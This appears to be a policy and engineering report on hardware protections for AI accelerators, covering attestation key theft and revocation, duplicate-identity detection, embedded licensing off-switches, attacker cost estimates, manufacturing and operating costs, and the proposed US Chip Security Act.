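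Software can reintroduce a shared key even when every processor has its own attestation key. Another of the team's targets, a blockchain network for private contracts called Secret, gave all of its validating machines the same master key. By attacking one machine, the researchers obtained a key that let them get the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data.

Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees and argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand.

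The vendors' position is consistent with their published threat models, but many customers had relied on more protection than those models promised. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in processors already in use with a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions.

The attack would not transfer directly to an H100, whose memory is inside the package and whose identity key is in fuses. An attacker would probably have to attack the die to extract that key, but would not need to do so to present a report from a GPU somewhere else.

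### Revoking a stolen key

When a device-unique key leaks, the manufacturer can add its certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers who check the list will reject it. Revoking a shared key is hardly practical because it would also shut out every honest owner of a chip that uses it.

Revocation works only if someone discovers that a key was stolen, and extracting a key may leave no trace that a remote verifier can see. The usual response to a flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors is to require newer firmware, but this does not shut out an attacker who already has a chip's root secret. AMD would have to individually revoke the chips whose secrets were stolen, without knowing which ones they are.

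Revocation through a manufacturer can also be slow, because someone has to report the theft and then wait for a new list. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a machine issue its own certificate for it, alongside the manufacturer's. The organisation could then withdraw its certificate immediately.

An expiry date limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft standard by Intel engineers for signed statements about who owns a machine. It has no built-in way to revoke a single statement and relies on expiry instead. The draft recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years, which could be most of an accelerator's useful life. Monthly renewal for 100,000 accelerators would take 1.2 million signatures a year, a light load for an automated service.

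Bronk and colleagues also describe a factory reset that gives an Intel machine a new identity, so that statements about the old one no longer apply. An owner can use the reset to get rid of a stolen identity, but under a licensing rule, a dishonest owner might also use it to get rid of a revoked one. To prevent this, a regulator would have to control who certifies new identities and keep a record linking them to the old ones.

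Revoking an identity key, like erasing one, does not stop a chip from computing. If the chip also needs regular licences, the provider can refuse to renew them.

### Binding a report to a machine

Chuang and colleagues report that networks affected by their work have begun to check whether processors are in secure data centres. A stricter option is to accept only processors on an approved list. Sakurai has built a tool for this that works with processors from several manufacturers:

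1. When an organisation installs a machine, it checks the manufacturer's evidence and reads the processor's unique identifier.
2. It signs a certificate for that identifier and publishes it.
3. At each attestation, the verifier checks the manufacturer's signatures as usual. It then compares the identifier in the verified evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.

If an attacker extracts a key from a processor at home, the third step fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor, which the organisation has never certified. The attacker can still impersonate that processor, but not one in the organisation's data centre. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

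*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) instead combines evidence from the processor and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in the same machine. The TPM is a separate security component whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. The processor and the TPM each record what the machine loaded at start-up, and the verifier checks that the records agree. This is meant to stop an attacker from pairing a processor in one place with a TPM in another.

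Sakurai objects that a TPM is another component to attack, with weaknesses of its own, and that it adds a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds. The first objection is stronger, because the delay would hardly matter for a training run that lasts weeks.

Both schemes depend on trusting the organisation that has the machine. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and Rezabek and colleagues expect a cloud provider to protect its reputation. This trust is reasonable when a bank rents computing power from a large provider. Under a licensing rule, the owner of the data centre may be the attacker, so an inspector would have to certify the machines and then seal or monitor them. For accelerators, the list should also record which GPUs belong in which server. Otherwise, an owner could still present a report from a GPU elsewhere.

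Most of the blockchain networks affected by these attacks now require more than a valid report to join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer in the field, every network that published a response either already had further admission controls or added them.

### Detecting duplicate identities

If an owner uses one stolen key for 10,000 machines, they all report the same identity. A regulator that received all the reports could notice the repetition immediately. Customers of confidential computing probably would not, because each sees only the reports for its own work. They would need a shared log, which would reduce privacy. Bronk and colleagues warn that others can use a machine's permanent identifier to track it.

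Such a log could show one identity being used in two places at once, or for more work than a single chip can do. Comparing the log with factory records would also expose invented identities. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, suggests using any archive of chip identifiers kept by TSMC, which manufactures most leading AI chips. Inspectors could check the chips in a shipment against a list of stolen ones. Ansari considers a registry of AI chips feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made chips on processes below 14 nanometres as of 2023. But anyone can copy an identifier, so each chip would also have to prove its identity with a key.

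An attacker could make duplicates less obvious by extracting 100 keys and using each one for 100 machines. With the earlier inputs, this would cost about $9 million. But an inspector who checked the identities of 25 machines chosen at random would find a duplicate about 96% of the time. To avoid duplicates altogether, the attacker would have to extract a separate key for every machine, at the high cost of attacking chips one by one.

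An attacker could do this more cheaply with broken accelerators. If a broken chip's keys are still readable, the attacker can destroy the chip while extracting them and gain an identity that no working chip is using. The registry would therefore have to record every chip that leaves service and reject its identity from then on.

### Off-switches with no secret to extract

The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) avoids key extraction by keeping secrets off the chip. Each of its thousands of security blocks controls a small but necessary operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

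1. At power-on its usage allowance is zero, and it generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip sends this number to the authoriser, usually through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for the number with a private key kept elsewhere.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

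The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and each block receives two licences a day for five years, there will be about 3.7 trillion old licences. The chance that a new number matches any of them is about 10⁻²⁶.

As with offline licensing in firmware, reading the chip does not help an attacker to write licences. To unlock the chip, the attacker would have to alter the blocks physically and then do the same on every other chip. If an alteration leaves the chip working with probability q, and the attacker has to alter m blocks, the survival rate is:

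y = qᵐ

With 1,000 blocks and q = 99.9%, about 37% of chips survive. With q = 99%, only about one in 23,000 does.

In the case more favourable to the attacker, if each alteration takes 15 minutes on a workstation that costs $200 an hour, each attempt on a chip costs $50,000. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost about $1.9 billion and take nearly 800 years of workstation time. That cost exceeds the budget of the clandestine billion-dollar project, which could afford the attack in the earlier example.

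These figures apply only if the attacker has to alter the blocks one at a time. A mistake in the blocks' logic, or a path through the accelerator that no block controls, could let the attacker bypass all the blocks on every chip. The proposal therefore calls for an audit of the layout to confirm that several blocks control each path.

The proposal allows about 40,000 transistors for each block, which Ansari considers tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against power analysis. His objection has some merit, because the circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. That leaves roughly 4,000 for the random number generator, the allowance counter, the controlled operation and any glitch detectors.

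His point about power analysis applies less to the main design, because power analysis reveals secrets and checking a signature with a public key does not use any. Glitch detectors would still need space, so designers might have to make the blocks larger and give up some die area. Nobody has yet built a working prototype that would settle the question.

### Several designs on one chip

Thousands of identical blocks share the same flaws, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests mixing several kinds on each chip. Some could use different signature algorithms, including ones designed to resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random number with a permanent licence counter. About 2,000 antifuse bits would be enough to count daily licences for five years.

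Two further variants do contain secrets. One shares a symmetric key with the authoriser. The other uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to supply 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. An attacker who had recorded the first 100 licences might know half of the bits, and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. Trying every combination at one guess per second would take about a year.

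Adding these variants does not give the attacker an easier way in, as long as the chip needs every kind of block to work. An attacker who extracts the secrets still has to defeat the public-key blocks. If each block has different secrets, reading one block's secrets does not unlock the next. However, the authoriser has to keep a copy of all these secrets, and a thief could steal it.

If three designs each had an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three did would be only 0.1%. The chance would be higher if the same engineers, software tools and factory produced all three, because the designs could then share a flaw. Using more designs also raises the chance of the opposite mistake, in which a block rejects valid licences and disables an honest owner's chip.

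### Commercial, non-state and state attackers

The table takes Ansari's three groups of attackers and adds what determines whether each attack scales.

| Attacker | Likely methods | Can one success extend to many chips? | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Modified firmware, flaws in licence checks, disguised workloads | Yes, if the chips have the same flaw | Signed firmware, secure boot, prompt updates |
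| Well-resourced non-state group | The same, plus power analysis and glitching | Yes, if the chips share a secret or one identity can serve many machines | Device-unique keys, hardened circuits, duplicate detection |
| State | The same, plus chip editing, full reverse engineering and supply-chain compromise | Chip editing does not; a supply-chain compromise does | Inspection, registries, audits of design and manufacture |

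If an attack costs $40,500 per chip, a firm that can get a licence would probably pay for one instead. A group that cannot get a licence will compare the attack with other ways to get computing power, such as renting it under a false name.

Ansari's view that states could not plausibly afford to attack thousands of chips one by one is more convincing for some chip designs than for others. With the illustrative inputs, unlocking 100,000 accelerators would cost about $4 billion, which a large state could pay if it considered AI a military priority. His view is more convincing for chips with many separate security blocks, because the work could take weeks per chip and would ruin many of the chips.

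### Compromise before the chip reaches its owner

Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states. An attacker who secretly changes a chip's design, or interferes with its manufacture or packaging, could put a backdoor into an entire production run. The attacker would pay once to develop the backdoor and then pay almost nothing per chip. For example, the backdoor could weaken the random number generator so that the security blocks repeat old numbers and accept old licences again.

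*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends catching such changes by auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If every chip in the run has the backdoor, examining one is enough, provided the examiners recognise the change among tens of billions of transistors. If only 1% of the chips have it, they would need to sample about 300, as for inspecting seals, but this inspection would destroy them all, at a cost of $9 million.

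In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine threats from design through manufacture and find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks by neutral organisations, with the strictest for the most critical chips. This could allow rival states to trust the same hardware, although manufacturers would have to share information they normally keep secret.

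An attacker can also steal a key before an honest buyer receives the chip. The buyer would then certify a genuine machine without knowing that someone else could impersonate it. Sakurai suggests resetting a new machine's identity data at installation. An identity key fixed in fuses, as on the H100, cannot be reset, so a buyer would need evidence, such as an intact seal, that nobody had tampered with the accelerator since it left the factory.

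## What the protections cost to make and run

A chip maker pays for protection on every accelerator it sells, including those nobody attacks. Extra circuits may add only a few dollars to each one, but lost computing power and difficult repairs to sealed machines can cost thousands.

### Standard circuits and new assembly steps

The cheapest protections consist of ordinary transistors and wires, which the factory makes in the same steps as the rest of the chip. Others need new materials or an extra assembly stage.

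| Protection | What it adds to manufacture | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM PUF | Standard memory cells and a decoder | Enrolling each chip; tests at several temperatures |
| Glitch detectors | Standard circuits | Calibration; unnecessary resets |
| Off-switch blocks | Standard circuits across the die | Design and checking; displaced computing circuits |
| Shield over the wiring | Lines in an existing metal layer | Less room for power and signal wires |
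| Opaque film on the back of the die | A coating step | Proving that the film survives years of heat |
| Enclosure with sensors | A new assembly around a board, tray or rack | Cooling, repair and false alarms |
| PUF cover | A patterned cover and its measuring circuit | Enrolment after assembly; failed starts |
| Nanothermite layer | A reactive material on the die | A new process; safety; chips lost to false alarms |

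An SRAM PUF takes up very little of a large chip. The 2,880 cells in the design by Maes and colleagues need about 17,000 transistors, at six per cell. The H100 has 80 billion, more than four million times as many. The decoder needs more transistors than the cells do, but still a negligible number for an accelerator.

### The area of 10,000 security blocks

Off-switch blocks need more space because there are thousands of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates the share of an H100's transistors that 10,000 blocks would use:

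10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Converting this to dollars requires the cost of a die. The number of complete dies of area S that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is about:

N = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63. TSMC negotiates its prices privately, but if a wafer costs $20,000 and two-thirds of the dies are usable, each usable die costs about $480, and 0.5% of that is $2.40.

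The extra silicon costs less than 0.01% of an illustrative $30,000 selling price. Even if wafers cost three times as much, the blocks would add only about $7.

A protection's share of a chip's transistors can understate its share of the chip's area, because some transistors are much larger than others. A thousand blocks that each store 10,000 secret bits would need 10 million antifuse cells, or about 0.01% of the H100's transistor count if each cell has one transistor. The RP2350's antifuse cells occupy roughly 0.27 square micrometres each. At that size, 10 million cells would cover 2.7 square millimetres, or 0.3% of the H100's die.

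The proposal also appears to understate the circuit area of the symmetric-key variant. It gives the area of a protected AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process. That area would hold only a few dozen logic gates, and even compact AES circuits need thousands.

A larger cost comes from the computing circuits that the blocks displace. The biggest accelerator dies are already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres, so a designer with no room left would have to remove computing circuits to fit the blocks. If that cut performance by 0.5% and the price fell in proportion, the maker would lose $150 per accelerator, about 60 times the cost of the blocks' silicon.

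Blocks could also slow the chip down if they delay signals that already arrive barely in time. By the same reckoning, a 1% slower clock would cost about $300. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends placing the blocks where signals have time to spare. The chip also needs wiring to carry random numbers and licences to and from every block, although a small processor already on the chip could manage this traffic.

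Finally, some blocks will have manufacturing defects. The chance of at least one defect in an area A is about:

1 − e^(−DA)

If D, the number of defects per unit area, is an illustrative 0.1 per square centimetre, about 0.4% of dies would have a defect in the four square millimetres that the blocks occupy. Makers already sell accelerators with faulty cores switched off, so a faulty block that controls a single core need not ruin the die, but one on a shared data route could. Testers would want to find such a block before the maker attaches expensive memory to the die.

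### Design, testing, keys and certification

Design and certification are mostly one-off costs, so their effect on the price of each chip depends on how many chips are made. If they came to $50 million, for example, they would add $50 per chip across a million accelerators but $5,000 per chip across 10,000. Large makers can therefore afford protection much more easily than small competitors.

Many PUFs reach the market as circuit designs that chip makers license from other companies. The chip maker usually pays an initial fee and a royalty on each chip. OpenTitan and Caliptra are free to use, but the maker still has to fit them into its chip and check the result. Ansari notes that open designs also let outsiders audit the security logic.

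Adding new circuits costs least when a maker is already designing a new chip. Changing an existing chip requires new photomasks, the patterned plates that the factory uses to print each layer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends building the licence provider's public key into the circuit and changing the key for each batch, which would require at least one new mask per batch.

Testing a destructive response is awkward because each successful test destroys a chip. To be 95% confident that the response fails on no more than 1% of accelerators, a maker would need about 300 successful tests in a row. At $30,000 each, those accelerators would be worth $9 million. Chips that had failed other tests could replace many of them, as long as their faults did not affect the response.

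The licence provider also has running costs. If a million accelerators each had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed two licences a day, the provider would have to sign about 230,000 licences per second. Assuming each hardware security module can sign 10,000 per second, the provider would need 24 of them, plus spares, and more if several parties had to approve each licence. This is affordable, but a firmware scheme with one licence per chip would need only about 23 signatures per second.

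Certification costs recur with each new version of a product. If accelerators changed every year and an evaluation took a year, the certificate would arrive as the next generation went on sale. A maker could reduce the problem by keeping the same security processor for several generations and certifying it separately, but the certificate would then provide little assurance about the rest of the accelerator.

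### Losses in operation

Protection that slows an accelerator or shortens its life can cost far more than the protection circuits. The estimates below treat losing a given share of an accelerator's computing as losing the same share of its $30,000 price.

| Source of cost | Assumption | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon for 10,000 blocks | 0.5% of a $480 die | $2.40 |
| One-off design and certification | $50 million shared by a million chips | $50 |
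| Computing circuits displaced by blocks | 0.5% of performance | $150 |
| Encryption of all memory traffic | 11% of performance, Petrie and Aarne's estimate for the H100 | $3,300 |
| No repairs for five years | 5% of accelerators fail each year | $3,500 |

False alarms add to these costs if they destroy the chip. If each accelerator averages one false alarm every 1,000 years, the average loss is $30 per accelerator per year, not counting interrupted work.

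The cost of supervising an accelerator with a separate processor is harder to estimate. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its incoming and outgoing data passes through such a processor. The cheapest alternative uses counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power. But they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

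### Repair inside a sealed unit

In an ordinary data centre, a technician can replace a failed accelerator. If nobody can open the enclosure, its computing power declines with each failure. At an assumed failure rate of 5% a year, about 77% of the accelerators would still work after five years. The average over that period would be about 88%, which accounts for the $3,500 in the table.

Sealing spares inside avoids the decline, but the operator has to buy them in advance. If idle spares fail as often as working accelerators, a tray that needs four accelerators would require three spares, or 75% extra, for a 95% chance of still having a full set after five years. A rack that needs 72 would require about 30, or 42% extra. Larger enclosures need proportionally fewer spares because any spare can replace any failed accelerator in the same enclosure.

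Both options look expensive compared with supervised repair. An approved technician could open the unit in front of an inspector, replace the faulty part, then seal and enrol the unit again. The operator would have to wait for an appointment, and an attacker could try to bribe or impersonate the technician. Or the maker could replace the whole unit and repair the faulty one at its own premises. This would suit trays better than racks, because racks are expensive to ship and removing one would take dozens of working accelerators out of service.

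### Development and the chips already sold

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the development of protected chips. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. If development began in December 2026, they would reach that level between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The second stage takes years because new chips only gradually outnumber old ones. If total computing power grows by a factor g each year, and every new chip has protection, the unprotected share after t years is:

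1/gᵗ

If computing power doubles every year, the unprotected share falls to about 6% after four years. If it grows by only 30% a year, the share is still 35% by then. These figures don't account for old chips that owners retire.

Even a small share can be enough to evade a rule. O'Gara and colleagues describe leading developers as training on more than 100,000 H100s. Someone who gathered that many old chips could repeat such a training run without hardware restrictions, although newer systems might be far ahead by then.

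A maker cannot add circuits to a chip after selling it, but it can offer new firmware, and a third party can build an enclosure around existing hardware. The owner may refuse both. A government would have more influence when the owner wants to resell the chip, move it abroad or get the maker's support. For other chips, it would have to rely on inspections and registries.

Ansari warns that waiting could also reduce governments' influence over manufacturers. A few companies in a few places make nearly all advanced chips, so a small number of agreements could cover most of the supply. If other countries built their own advanced factories during the years it takes to develop the protections, rules that relied on those companies would cover less of the market.

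### Who pays and who benefits

Customers of confidential computing benefit from better protection and may pay extra for it. Buyers have less reason to pay for protection that enforces a licensing rule, because it would limit what they can do and mainly benefit the public and other countries. If only one maker added such protection, it could lose sales to competitors.

Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept another government having the power to switch off their accelerators. Requiring several governments to agree to any shutdown could reassure them, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

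Still, chip makers may readily adopt usage controls that earn them money. O'Gara and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's terms forbid some uses of its cheaper gaming cards, yet customers have connected large numbers of them to train AI. Hardware controls could enforce those terms and protect sales of the more expensive data-centre products. Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee, as similar to offline licensing.

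One argument for protecting only data-centre chips is cost, since $150 of protection adds 0.5% to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator but 30% to that of a $500 gaming card. Another is that the rule would cover very few chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

The disadvantage is that owners could switch to gaming cards, as some already have. A rule could cover any chip above a performance threshold, however the maker markets it. Or it could exempt gaming cards but limit how quickly they can exchange data with one another, since training a large model across many chips depends on fast connections.

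### What US law would require

The main US proposal for security features on exported AI chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026, and on 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House.

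Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the negotiated text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. According to a former White House official they quote, it would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. None of this was law when the text came out, but the House could vote that week.

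A detailed version of the tracking rule appears in an amendment from June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that exported data-centre AI chips should have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the law's enactment. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. Despite the name, it need not be part of the chip. The Commerce Department could accept:

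- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- statements from a reliable company that it can account for all of its chips and controls their repair and disposal
- location checks through a trusted server, using software or firmware
- other methods that give significant confidence

The amendment does not require tamper protection. It states that it does not direct the department to require either features that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. A tamper response that disabled the chip would probably fall under the first exclusion, but a seal would not. The rule would not apply to chips in the United States.

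Physical protection might follow. Within two years, the department would have to assess methods of preventing tampering, including their cost, their effect on performance and any new weaknesses they introduce. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. It could then choose to require better mechanisms within another two years.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the same four-year delay in the committee's March version. If the law took effect in December 2026, a requirement for hardware protection might not arrive until December 2030. Makers that waited for the requirement before starting work would finish developing the protection between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by CNAS's estimate, and it would take another four years to become widespread.

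Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which would give owners time to hide evidence. The duty to report tampering has weakened too. The original bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, covered credible information about any attempt to tamper. The March version would have required the department to include such reports in its final rule, but the June amendment only allows it to.

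Cost helps explain why the legislation begins with location checks. Ansari cites an estimate that software-based checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, using a few dozen servers. That is less than a dollar per chip if spread over a million chips. The checks would work on many chips already in use, although a stolen key would defeat them.

### Mandates, purchase commitments and export incentives

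A mandate would prevent makers from undercutting one another by leaving out protection. It could specify the attack that a chip must withstand and let each maker choose how to meet the standard. With a four-year deadline, makers could include the circuits in a new generation of chips instead of redesigning an existing one.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association objected even to tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But NVIDIA, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The claim rests on Foster's account of their conversations, since NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and it concerns tracking, not sealed enclosures. The association's objection would be more convincing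 against a mandate for sealed enclosures, because nobody has shown that such an enclosure can protect a modern accelerator at full power.

A mandate in one country could also help foreign competitors that do not have to comply. Huizenga's amendment addresses this with an annual review of foreign chips and a power to waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. But the waiver could weaken the mandate, since a chipmaker expecting a waiver would have less reason to invest.

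A government or large cloud company could commit to buying protected accelerators before they exist. If it ordered 100,000, an illustrative development cost of $50 million would come to $500 per accelerator, less than 2% of the price. The buyer could also test the protection in real data centres before any government required it. A purchase commitment would work well for protection that cloud customers want anyway.

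The buyers who volunteer for a purchase commitment are unlikely to be those a regulator worries about, and a maker could sell protected accelerators to them and unprotected ones to everyone else. A maker is less likely to do this when the protection is built into the die, because producing two versions would require a second set of masks. It might instead put the circuits in every chip but leave them inactive in some, and a later rule could then take effect much sooner.

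Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department would recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should be eligible for export to more destinations, an incentive that would give makers access to more customers. The extra sales could pay for the protection circuits. If protection cost $200 per accelerator and each additional sale earned $10,000 before that cost, a maker would break even by increasing sales by just over 2%.

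O'Gara and colleagues doubt that this would persuade governments to remove existing controls, because governments would need extremely high confidence in the hardware. They think reliable location checks could more realistically spare additional countries from new controls. Makers would also have to invest for years before learning whether the protection was good enough to earn wider access. A government could reduce that risk by publishing the required standard and the destinations it would open before development begins.
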